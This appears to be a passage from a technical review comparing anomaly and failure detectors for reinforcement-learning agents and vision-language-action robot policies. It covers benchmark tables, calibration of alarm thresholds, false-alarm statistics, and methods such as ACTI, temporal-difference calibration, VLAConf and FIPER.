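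| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average clean state | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Separation of neighbouring trajectories | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM ranked anomalous steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data, and many anomalous scores reached it only late in the episode or never. For dynamics scaling, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and an average delay of 297 steps. The time-series detector had a lower AUROC of 0.899 but averaged a delay of only 27 steps.

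PEDM's AUROC also depended heavily on the size of the change. It was 0.61 when Mittag and colleagues enlarged every change in state by 15%, and reached 0.93 only when they more than doubled the changes. The kernel density detector, which ignores actions and transitions, was the best at detecting a stuck actuator, with an AUROC of 0.919. A lander that keeps firing the wrong engine soon reaches states it rarely visited in normal flight, so a detector can recognise the fault's effects from the states alone.

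### Six environments and ten policies

The July ranking came from a single agent. For the November ranking, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each of six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a small version of the video game Breakout. They refitted every detector for each policy.

They also chose each anomaly's strength by how much it changed the trajectories, without looking at any detector's results. An anomaly qualified in an environment if its effect grew properly with its strength and the simulation stayed stable. Of the 54 combinations of anomaly and environment, 39 qualified, but only four anomalies qualified in all six environments: noise, readings set to zero, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. The headline ranking averages those four, so three quarters of it comes from corrupted recordings and only one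 quarter from a fault that changes what happens in the environment.

The false-positive rate in the table is the one at 95% detection.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11 |
| ACTI plus occupancy | 0.957 | 0.130 | 16 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 0.150 | 18 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 13 |
| Forward prediction error | 0.911 | 0.240 | 12 |
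| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.206 | 46 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 0.285 | 132 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 0.221 | 39 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27 |
| Occupancy | 0.862 | 0.350 | 60 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.329 | 31 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.385 | 53 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 0.505 | 183 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.608 | 47 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 0.829 | 225 |

The study introduces a method called Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI). The occupancy score measures how far a state-action pair lies from the clean average. ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest anomalies, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. ACTI also took about 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM.

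### Why ensemble disagreement trails

Each network in the ensemble predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the disagreement score is the spread among these predictions. The score does not depend on the state that actually followed, so it is low when all the networks make the same wrong prediction, however large the error. The forward prediction error uses only one network but compares its prediction with the actual next state, and it scored 0.911 against 0.864 for disagreement.

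The gap is this small partly because corrupted readings make the input itself unusual, which can be enough to make the networks disagree. Anomalies in the dynamics are a harder test, but they qualified in only some environments, and the main ranking leaves them out. The table gives AUROC.

| Anomaly | Environment | Disagreement | Forward error | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics scaling | LunarLander | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 |
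| Dynamics scaling | Acrobot | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| Dynamics scaling | Breakout | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| Gradual drift | LunarLander | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.729 |
| Gradual drift | Acrobot | 0.563 | 0.798 | 0.894 |
| Gradual drift | Breakout | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.667 |

The LunarLander and Acrobot results fit the familiar-state argument. Scores that depend only on the current state and action do little better than guessing, while scores that use the next state detect the change. Breakout is an exception, probably because scaling its dynamics produced observations unlike any in the normal game. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses only the current observation, also scored 0.835 there.

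An agent's value ensemble has the same blind spot, but it predicts returns rather than next states, so the 0.864 is not an estimate of how well value disagreement would work as a detector.

Mittag and colleagues could have computed a rough version of that score, because their agents for the simulated robots used TD3, which trains two value networks. The July agent had random noise built into its weights, so repeated passes through it would also have given different Q-values. But neither study reports the spread of Q-values, the entropy of the agent's actions or a learned confidence head.

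### Comparing transitions forward and backward

A large prediction error doesn't always mean that something is wrong. When a running robot's foot hits the ground, the next state is hard to predict even in normal conditions. ACTI tries to cancel this difficulty with two models. One estimates how likely the next state is, given the current state and action. The other works backward and estimates how likely the current state is, given the next state and the action. If the moment is hard to predict in both directions, the difference between the two should stay normal:

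$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Here $q_f$ is the likelihood under the forward model and $q_r$ the likelihood under the backward one. ACTI then measures how far $i_t$ is from its usual value at that point in the episode:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

The average $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ come from clean episodes, separately for each time step. If $i_{300}$ averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then values of 3.5 and 0.5 both give a $z$ of 3. The anomaly score is the average of the latest 20 values of $z_t$.

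To test whether the backward model helped, Mittag and colleagues built ACTI-Forward, which uses only the forward likelihood, with the same calibration and averaging. Compared with the full version, its AUROC was 0.002 higher (within chance), its AUPRC was slightly but significantly better, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. They suggest that calibrating each time step may already have removed part of the difficulty that the backward model was meant to cancel, and they recommend ACTI-Forward.

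The averaging contributed much more. At medium severity, averaging 20 values instead of using only the latest raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added four steps of delay. That gain is about as large as ACTI's 0.041 lead over PEDM in the main ranking. The study describes no such averaging for PEDM, so much of the lead may come from a step that would have helped PEDM too.

Calibrating each time step separately, instead of using one average for the whole episode, raised the AUROC by 0.009 and cut the detection delay by 16 steps. It also gives operators a practical way to handle drift, because in real use they have no matching clean episode for comparison.

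The calibration and averaging require only scores recorded in clean episodes, so an operator could apply them to an agent's confidence score without changing the agent. They can't help if the score contains no information about the anomaly.

The absolute value in the formula for $z_t$ also mattered. On Breakout at medium severity, the signed difference gave an AUROC of 0.491 and its negative gave 0.548, while the absolute difference gave 0.922. The anomalies sometimes raised $i_t$ and sometimes lowered it. A confidence score might behave the same way, since an unfamiliar input can raise a network's confidence. An alarm that sounds only when confidence drops would then miss some anomalies that an alarm for unusual values in either direction would catch.

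### Shuffled and delayed readings

The main ranking leaves out the two anomalies most directly related to time, the correlation break and the observation delay. The correlation break qualified in five of the six environments, and the observation delay in only two. In the other four, a longer delay sometimes had a smaller effect, perhaps because a running robot repeats its movements, so readings delayed by nearly a full stride resemble the current ones.

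A correlation break keeps every value of the chosen readings but shuffles their order. ACTI detected it with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, PEDM with 0.88 to 0.96 and ensemble disagreement with 0.67 to 0.91. Shuffling is almost the reverse of the correlated noise that Nasvytis and colleagues studied. Their noise made neighbouring errors more alike, whereas shuffling makes readings jump from one step to the next, so a transition model predicts them badly. Shuffling can also create impossible combinations, such as a lander whose legs touch the ground while it is high in the air, and these could affect a score computed from a single observation.

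The observation delay leaves no such traces. With a delay of $k$ steps, any score computed from one reading alone is the clean score from $k$ steps earlier:

$$S^{\text{delayed}}_t = S^{\text{clean}}_{t-k}$$

In LunarLander the delay is at most ten steps, and the comparison covers 334 steps. The delayed episode and its clean version therefore contain almost the same scores, slightly shifted, which makes the AUROC close to 0.5 for any network. The three detectors that score single observations for their distance, rarity or reconstruction error got 0.504, 0.509 and 0.507. Entropy or a learned confidence head would have done no better on these recordings. The agent flew with the correct readings, so this test can't show whether delayed ones would make it oscillate and reach unfamiliar states.

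A delay can be detected only by checking the readings against the action, because two successive delayed readings form a real transition that belongs to an earlier action. In LunarLander, the full version of ACTI scored about 0.68, the version without actions scored 0.517, and PEDM scored 0.733. Ensemble disagreement, which receives the action but not the next state, scored 0.518. On Breakout, DEXTER+C came first with 0.720, and PEDM scored 0.540.

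### How many clean episodes raise an alarm

In November, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so about 5% of normal steps set off an alarm. A clean episode of 500 steps therefore has 25 false alarms on average. An operator will care more about how many clean episodes contain at least one false alarm, which depends on how the scores are correlated across steps.

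Take a stricter false-alarm rate of 1% per step and clean episodes of 200 steps. If the scores are independent, the share of episodes with at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} = 0.87$$

If the score is constant within each episode, only 1% of episodes contain an alarm, because each episode is either entirely above or entirely below the threshold. Both cases average two alarm steps per episode. For a bell-shaped score in which each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, roughly a third of episodes contain an alarm.

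*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026), a paper on monitoring factory processes, shows that if the false-alarm rate per step is at most $\alpha$, the chance of a false alarm within $m$ steps is at most $m\alpha$. This holds however the scores are correlated. To guarantee that at most 1% of 200-step episodes raise a false alarm, $\alpha$ has to be 0.005%, or one step in 20,000. That rate is almost exactly right for independent scores, but 200 times stricter than necessary for a score that stays constant throughout each episode. It is also hard to set a threshold for such a low rate, because the 20 clean episodes that Mittag and colleagues used to set thresholds in LunarLander contain at most 10,000 steps.

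False alarms also distort the detection delays. Nguyen and Wang give the average time to the first false alarm as $1/\alpha$ steps when the scores are independent. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector that ignored its input and raised alarms at random would have a delay of about 20 steps, shorter than the 27 of ensemble disagreement and not much longer than ACTI's 11 or PEDM's 13. Chance alarms usually take longer to arrive if clean scores are correlated, so part of the difference in delay between two detectors may reflect how smooth their scores are. PEDM's delay of 272 steps in July came with a threshold that normal steps almost never crossed, so it is not comparable with the 13 steps here.

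### What 10,000 correlated steps are worth

Correlation also affects how precisely recorded data can set a threshold. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives the variance of the average of $n$ correlated values, when $n$ is large, as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\tau, \qquad \tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_k$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single value and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart. For independent values, $\tau = 1$. If each value depends only on the one before, with correlation $\rho$, then $\rho_k = \rho^k$ and the sum gives $\tau = (1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. The number of independent values that would give an equally precise average is therefore

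$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, 10,000 steps estimate the average score about as precisely as 256 independent steps would. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 0.0625, compared with 0.01 for independent steps, so a 95% confidence interval is about six times as wide.

An error of that size can ruin a cumulative alarm such as DEXTER+C. If the clean average it subtracts is 0.0625 too low, the total rises by an extra 12.5 over a 200-step episode in which nothing is wrong.

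The formula assumes that the scores behave the same way throughout an episode. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the rewards of a fixed HalfCheetah agent over 10,000 episodes. The correlations lasted for hundreds of steps and changed during the episode, so no single value of $\rho$ could describe them. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) applies the formula to conversations with language models but sets the number of conversations as the minimum for $n_{\text{eff}}$. For an agent, the corresponding minimum would be the number of episodes.

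The figure of 256 also applies to the average, not to a high percentile, where the clustering of extreme scores matters. If the score is constant within each episode, 10,000 steps from 50 episodes contain only 50 different values, and the episode with the highest score determines the 1% threshold.

Greenberg and Mannor avoid these formulas by resampling whole episodes. They join randomly chosen clean episodes into a long simulated run, apply the alarm test throughout, and record the most extreme result. They repeat this many times and set the threshold so that only 5% of the runs cross it. In three control tasks, this kept the chance of a false alarm near 5% over 30 or 50 episodes, even though the rewards were strongly correlated.

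They monitored rewards, but the method works for any number recorded at every step, so it could also set the threshold for an agent's confidence. Its main drawback is the amount of data it needs. They used 3,000 to 10,000 clean episodes per task, although 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah.

Episodes from the same agent are not independent either, because they share its behavior and the detectors fitted to its recordings. In November, Mittag and colleagues therefore computed confidence intervals for AUROC by resampling policies, counting each policy as one observation. The intervals run from 0.953 to 0.963 for ACTI and from 0.914 to 0.921 for PEDM. The July intervals came from resampling 20 episodes of one agent, so they do not show how much the results would change with a different agent.

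## Changing a robot policy so that its confidence predicts failure

Much of the newest work on network confidence scores concerns robot arms. Their policies are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. These models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards. Researchers usually want the score to predict whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether its input is unfamiliar. Some retrain the policy to get such a score, while others leave it unchanged.

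### How far each score reaches into the network

The table orders the main options roughly from the smallest intervention in the network to the largest.

| Source of the score | Access it needs | Main cost | Can it change the agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Outputs | Almost none | No |
| Frozen probe | Internal activations and recorded runs | Training a small model | No |
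| Sampling with dropout | Dropout layers, normally added before training | Many passes per step | Yes, by disturbing learning |
| Added confidence head | Architecture and training loss | Another loss term to tune | Yes, through the shared layers |
| Ensemble | The whole training procedure | Several times the training and memory | Yes, if the members choose actions jointly |
| Retraining for confidence | Weights | New training, usually with recorded failures | Yes |

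The order is not strict. Sampling takes little work to set up if the network already has dropout layers, but agents can struggle to learn with dropout. DeVries and Taylor trained their confidence head together with the classifier, so the head's loss also changed the layers they shared. A head trained later, with the network's weights fixed, is the same as a frozen probe.

For large policies, a linear probe needs far less compute than an ensemble. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe on π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy with 3.6 billion parameters, took 0.026 milliseconds per query. An ensemble of five copies of that policy would have 18 billion parameters.

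A monitor that only reads the network can still affect the robot by adding delay. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) warn in *VLA-FAIL* that this delay can disturb control and push the robot into unfamiliar states.

### Teaching action probabilities to predict the outcome

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, retrained OpenVLA-7B, a VLA with about 7 billion parameters, so that its own action probabilities would indicate likely failure. At each step the policy outputs seven action tokens, one for each dimension of the movement. The confidence score averages the highest probability in each dimension:

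$$c(o) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \max_k\, p_d(k \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is the current image and instruction, and $p_d(k \mid o)$ is the probability of option $k$ in dimension $d$. Training uses pairs of observations from the same task, with $o^+$ from a successful run and $o^-$ from a failed one. Both come from nearly the same point in their runs, measured as a fraction of each run's length. The loss is

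$$L = \left[\max\left(0,\ 0.2 - c(o^+) + c(o^-)\right)\right]^2$$

If confidence is 0.70 in the successful run and 0.65 in the failed one, the gap is 0.15 short of the required 0.2, so the loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. At 0.80 and 0.55, the gap exceeds 0.2 and the loss is zero. The method needs only the outcome of each run, so it avoids the problem that rules out the original confidence head, which needs correct action labels.

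However, a failed run can contain many good actions, and the loss lowers confidence in those too. Godwin limits this effect by taking failed observations only from the last 130 steps of a run. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts 8.4 million parameters added to the attention layers. These parameters affect the policy's outputs, so training them can change its actions.

The experiment used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, each with 50 starting configurations. It used 350 of these 500 configurations for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. The original policy succeeded on 243 of the 500, including 58 of the 100 test configurations.

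For comparison, Godwin trained three probes on the frozen policy's activations, using the same kind of outcome labels. The linear probe has 4,097 parameters. The other two are small neural networks, one of which averages the activations over the latest 25 steps. The AUROC in the table measures how well each method separates failed runs from successful ones.

| Score | AUROC at step 130 | AUROC at step 260 | Average | Task success |
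|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained confidence | 0.7004 | 0.7780 | 0.7392 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.6297 | 0.6575 | 0.6436 | 58% |
| Network probe, 25-step average | 0.6268 | 0.6160 | 0.6214 | 58% |
| Network probe, single step | 0.6433 | 0.5860 | 0.6146 | 58% |
| Original confidence | 0.4278 | 0.4693 | 0.4485 | 58% |

The last row uses the least certain of the seven dimensions instead of their average. With this summary used both before and after retraining, the AUROC rose from 0.4485 to 0.7327, so the choice of summary does not explain the gain. But the retrained robot may visit different states, which could account for some of the gain.

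The training pairs and the test steps also come from different parts of the run. The 500 recorded runs averaged 406 steps, so if failed runs continue to a common time limit, as is usual on this benchmark, their last 130 steps all come after step 275. The test uses only the first 260 steps, so what the policy learned from the training pairs also applied to earlier steps.

### What three seeds and 100 configurations can show

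The improvement over the original confidence is clear, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.40 from resampling the test configurations. The gain of 0.096 over the linear probe is uncertain because its interval, −0.01 to 0.20, includes zero. With 58 successes and 42 failures, an AUROC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a difference of this size is hard to distinguish from noise.

On the 50 validation configurations, the order was reversed. The retrained confidence scored 0.630, while the linear probe scored 0.703 and the other two probes 0.732 and 0.738, so an operator choosing a method from these scores would have picked a probe.

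The fall in task success is just as uncertain. The three retrained policies, which differ in their random seeds, succeeded on 58, 54 and 53 test configurations. If the seeds are random draws, a 95% interval for the change runs from about −10 to +4 percentage points. On the validation set, success rose from 46% to 57%. Over both sets, the original policy succeeded on 81 of 150 configurations, and the retrained policies averaged about 84.

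These results therefore neither establish nor rule out that retraining harmed the robot's performance. Multiplying all of a token's logits by the same positive number changes the confidence without changing the chosen action, but other updates can change the action. A frozen probe cannot, which is a strong practical argument for using one while the difference in AUROC remains unresolved.

Godwin also tried penalizing departures from the original policy's outputs. At six increasing penalty strengths, the validation AUROC was 0.630, 0.476, 0.570, 0.630, 0.555 and 0.566. These differences look more like noise than a trend, so the selection of a zero penalty is little evidence about whether such a penalty helps.

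### Making successive predictions agree

The paired loss treats each step of a run separately. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the order of the steps. It leaves the policy unchanged and trains a small network to predict success from what has happened so far.

The direct way to train such a predictor is to label every step with the final outcome of its run. Temporal-difference calibration trains each prediction to match the next one, and only the last prediction to match the outcome:

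$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\right)^2 + \left(f(h_T) - y\right)^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $f(h_t)$ is the predicted probability of success, and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The later prediction in each pair comes from a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, so training moves the earlier prediction toward the later one.

Suppose 70% of runs that reach a firm grasp go on to succeed, but one run reaches it by an unusual route and then drops the cup. Direct training labels the unusual early steps 0, whereas temporal-difference training gives them a target near 0.7, based on the outcomes of other runs that reached a firm grasp. Temporal-difference training doesn't create more independent outcomes, but it uses the outcomes of all runs that pass through a stage to estimate the chance of success from there.

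The formula is a squared temporal-difference error with no discounting and a single reward at the end. Unlike Q-learning, it doesn't take a maximum over possible next actions, because it is meant to estimate the value of the policy that produced the runs. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that the policy's value function gives the lowest possible Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. This is because the mean minimizes expected squared error, and the mean of a 0-or-1 outcome is the probability of success.

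They also explain why raw action probabilities predict failure poorly. When a robot arm moves without holding anything, it doesn't matter whether the gripper opens or closes. If the human demonstrators did both at random, a policy that copied them will be uncertain about the gripper even though the situation is safe.

The researchers tested four VLAs on LIBERO-10 and two real robot arms, WidowX and Franka. The table gives AUROC on tasks excluded from the predictor's training, averaged over 21 random seeds. "Direct" means training on the final outcome, and "TD" means temporal-difference training. All learned predictors in the table are recurrent networks.

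| Policy and test | Best raw score | Action probabilities, direct | Action probabilities, TD | Internal features, direct | Internal features, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
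| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | none | none | none | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Raw scores, such as the highest probability or the average entropy, mostly predict failure about as well as guessing, as in Godwin's test of the original OpenVLA. A learned predictor does much better with the same probabilities. Temporal-difference training helped most with UniVLA and made almost no difference with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. With internal features, it raised the AUROC in three rows and lowered it in three.

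The method did worse with a network that has no memory. Compared with direct training using a standard loss, it lowered that network's AUROC on unseen tasks in all six settings, meaning the network's probabilities ranked the runs less well. It improved the Brier score in five of the six, so the probabilities were more accurate on average.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use whole successful runs to set an alarm threshold that varies over time. Like the thresholds set from whole trajectories of two-armed robots, this threshold limits false alarms over an entire run and does not require the steps to be independent.

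### Counting familiar situations

In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) first measure familiarity and add outcomes later. They freeze the policy and train a small network on the policy's internal features, using only successful demonstrations. Each recorded step gets a random target, a list of +1s and −1s like the results of coin flips. The network learns to predict this list from the features and the step number.

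For a situation that occurred once, the network can reproduce the flips exactly, so its squared output averages 1. If a situation occurred 100 times with different flips each time, the best prediction is the average of those flips, and its expected square is 0.01. In general, the expected square after $n$ occurrences is $1/n$, so a large output indicates a rare situation. The formula does not cover situations that never occurred, where the output depends on how the network generalises.

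A two-parameter formula, fitted to labelled successes and failures, then converts the score into a probability of success. This assumes that the policy is more likely to succeed in familiar situations. That is plausible for a policy that copies successful demonstrations, because it has learned what to do in those situations.

On π0.5, the method detected failures with an AUROC of 0.876. A linear predictor trained with success and failure labels on the same kind of frozen features scored 0.731, and DeepSVDD, a novelty detector, scored 0.571. The Brier scores were closer, at 0.068 for the new method, 0.072 for the linear predictor and 0.094 for a constant guess. On a version of OpenVLA, the new method took 64.9 milliseconds per query, compared with 712.9 milliseconds for a rival method that repeats the query with reworded instructions.

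Huang and colleagues then let an expert policy take over briefly when confidence was low. Task success rose from 88.7% to 94.7% when the expert helped in 10% of runs, but was only 89.7% when it helped in a randomly chosen 9%. Increasing confidence-based help to 30% of runs lowered success to 92.0%. They set these help rates by ranking complete test runs, which an operator could not do while the robot was still working.

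### Failed runs last longer

On LIBERO, a run ends when the robot completes its task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. Any score that rises with time can therefore separate failures from successes when researchers compare whole runs. The drifting scores in Mittag and colleagues' clean episodes are misleading in the same way.

Including the step number helped VLAConf much more halfway through a run than at the start. On the OpenVLA variant, it improved the Brier score from 0.169 to 0.161 before the robot moved, and from 0.166 to 0.107 at the halfway point. Huang and colleagues explain that the meaning of a situation depends on the stage of the task: an open gripper is normal before a grasp but worrying after a lift. But if halfway means half of each run's own length, the failed runs were also at later steps, which are rare in successful demonstrations, so the step number alone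 may have helped predict failure.

The same question affects the linear probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues. They trained it on successful demonstrations to estimate the fraction of the task still remaining, $\hat\zeta_t$. The anomaly score is how far the robot has fallen behind a typical success:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If successes take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. A probe output of 0.7 then gives a score of 0.45.

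Scoring each run by its highest value gave an AUROC of 0.909 without any failure data. However, a broken probe that always output 0.5 would produce a score that rises steadily with time, ranking long failed runs above short successes. The AUROC for single steps was 0.788. With false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the probe caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

Comparing runs at the same step removes much of this problem. Godwin compares them at steps 130 and 260, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues stop at the length of the shortest run in each task. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) also trains separate baselines on task identity, progress and time remaining, which can show whether a probe detects more than how far along a run is.

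### Combining novelty with erratic actions

VLA-FAIL uses two warning signs and needs no examples of failure. One is the distance between the policy's last-layer features and those from its training data, measured as a Mahalanobis distance to account for how much each feature normally varies. The policies tested, π0.5 and a smaller VLA called X-VLA, begin each plan from random noise, which also affects their features, so the researchers always use the same noise sample when computing the distance.

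The other sign is disagreement between successive plans. Each policy plans a series of movements, carries out the first part and plans again, so the old and new plans overlap. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 30 cm two steps from now and the new one puts it at 36 cm. The detector divides that 6 cm mismatch by the range of the planned movement, so it counts more during slow, precise work. It then smooths the result over time, because a single change of plan is often harmless.

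The alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold. Computing both scores added 1.3% to π0.5's running time and 2.2% to X-VLA's. On a real block-handling task with π0.5, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.95 for plan disagreement, 0.73 for feature distance and 0.81 for the combination. For X-VLA on a drawer task, the figures were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91. The combination is useful mainly because an operator cannot know beforehand which score will work better.

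Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction. In these cases, the features look normal and the plans agree, so neither score rises.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high. Its novelty score comes from random network distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on successful runs. The small network copies those outputs poorly on unfamiliar observations.

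The other score samples many plans and measures their entropy. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its plans may form two tight groups. The variance is then large, but the entropy is lower than if the plans were scattered. This partly answers the objection that a policy with several good options looks uncertain. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps. When the researchers used single steps instead, the detector flagged most successful runs.

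In tests on three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. Its accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, was 0.78. On average, it raised the alarm after 30% of the maximum run length. When either score alone could raise the alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

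A more cautious threshold gave the same accuracy, catching 72% of failures and flagging 16% of successes, but its average alarm came at 47% of the maximum length. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for this threshold, but not for the one used for the headline results. They chose the window and the type of threshold based on performance across the test environments, so the published accuracy may be slightly too high.

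The two detectors use opposite rules, but the evidence does not show that either rule is generally better. With a constant threshold, FIPER's accuracy was 0.73 when it required both scores and 0.68 when it required either.

### Novelty and failure are different targets

A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen and drop a cup in a familiar one, so Römer and colleagues sorted runs by both condition (normal or altered) and outcome (success or failure). On average, their scores were higher for failures in normal conditions than for successes in altered ones. This order is right for a failure alarm and fits Haider and colleagues' view that only harmful changes should count. However, an alarm that must detect every departure from training, as Mittag and colleagues define OOD, should give the runs in altered conditions the higher scores.

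*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, using the same kind of accuracy as FIPER. A Mahalanobis detector's accuracy fell from 0.670 on tasks it had seen to 0.513 on new ones. The accuracy of scores based on token probabilities stayed between 0.49 and 0.53 on both.

Their own detector, a recurrent network that takes the frozen policy's features as input, scored 0.852 and 0.834. It is trained mainly to make the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one, so good early actions in a failed run need no failure label. Replacing the recurrent network with one that processes a single window of steps lowered the average accuracy from 0.843 to 0.765.

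Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar pattern with π0.5. On tasks missing from the detector's training data, FIPER's novelty score fell from 0.874 to 0.661, while the progress probe fell only from 0.909 to 0.900. The novelty detector may still have been working correctly, because a new task is novel even when the robot succeeds at it, and the test counts an alarm in that case as a mistake.

But a failure predictor can also face inputs outside its training distribution. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved their predictor from OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator to OpenVLA on the WidowX robot, its AUROC fell to 0.537. Its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%, which means it often assigned high probability to the wrong outcome. An operator may therefore still need a novelty score to show when the failure predictor is unreliable.

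### From imitation to reinforcement learning

OpenVLA and its variant, UniVLA, X-VLA, the π0 policies and FIPER's single-task policies all learned by imitation in these experiments. None of the detector results above comes from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so applying each method to such agents requires a separate justification.

Temporal-difference calibration has the best case for carrying over to reinforcement learning agents. An imitation-trained policy has no critic, so researchers have to train a success predictor afterwards. Many reinforcement learning agents already have a critic, which learns from almost the same formula as that predictor. If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, the critic is trained to estimate the probability of success. But critics often learn from shaped rewards and from older versions of the policy, so an operator would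 still need to refit the predictor to recorded runs of the finished agent.

A probe on a frozen network needs only the network's activations, but these must contain the relevant information. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built. It detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, while the probe on π0.5 reached 0.93 in the same test. Much of the useful information was therefore available without training on robot actions. An agent trained from scratch on a small game has no pretrained model to build on, and Trinh and colleagues found little or no sign of the misplaced coin in their CoinRun agent's features.

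The familiarity scores in VLAConf and FIPER come from research on exploration in reinforcement learning, where they direct agents toward rarely visited states, so they should be easy to add to a reinforcement learning agent. Plan disagreement is harder to transfer because most of the agents in the earlier experiments choose one action at a time and have no overlapping plans to compare.

Retraining an agent's action probabilities is riskier if the agent samples its actions from them. OpenVLA in Godwin's experiment always takes the most probable token, so its confidence can change while its actions stay the same. If retraining lowers a sampling agent's top probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent takes other actions four times as often, even though its most probable action is the same.

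Failure prediction can also speed up learning from rewards. *ActProbe* (2026) uses a probe on the policy's action outputs to stop training runs that seem likely to fail. The reward arrives only at the final step, so little is lost by ending a failing run early. With this method, the policy reached the same final success rate as with ordinary training, using 2.9 times fewer interactions with the environment. However, if the probe wrongly stopped an unusual run that would have succeeded, the policy would miss a reward it could have learned from.
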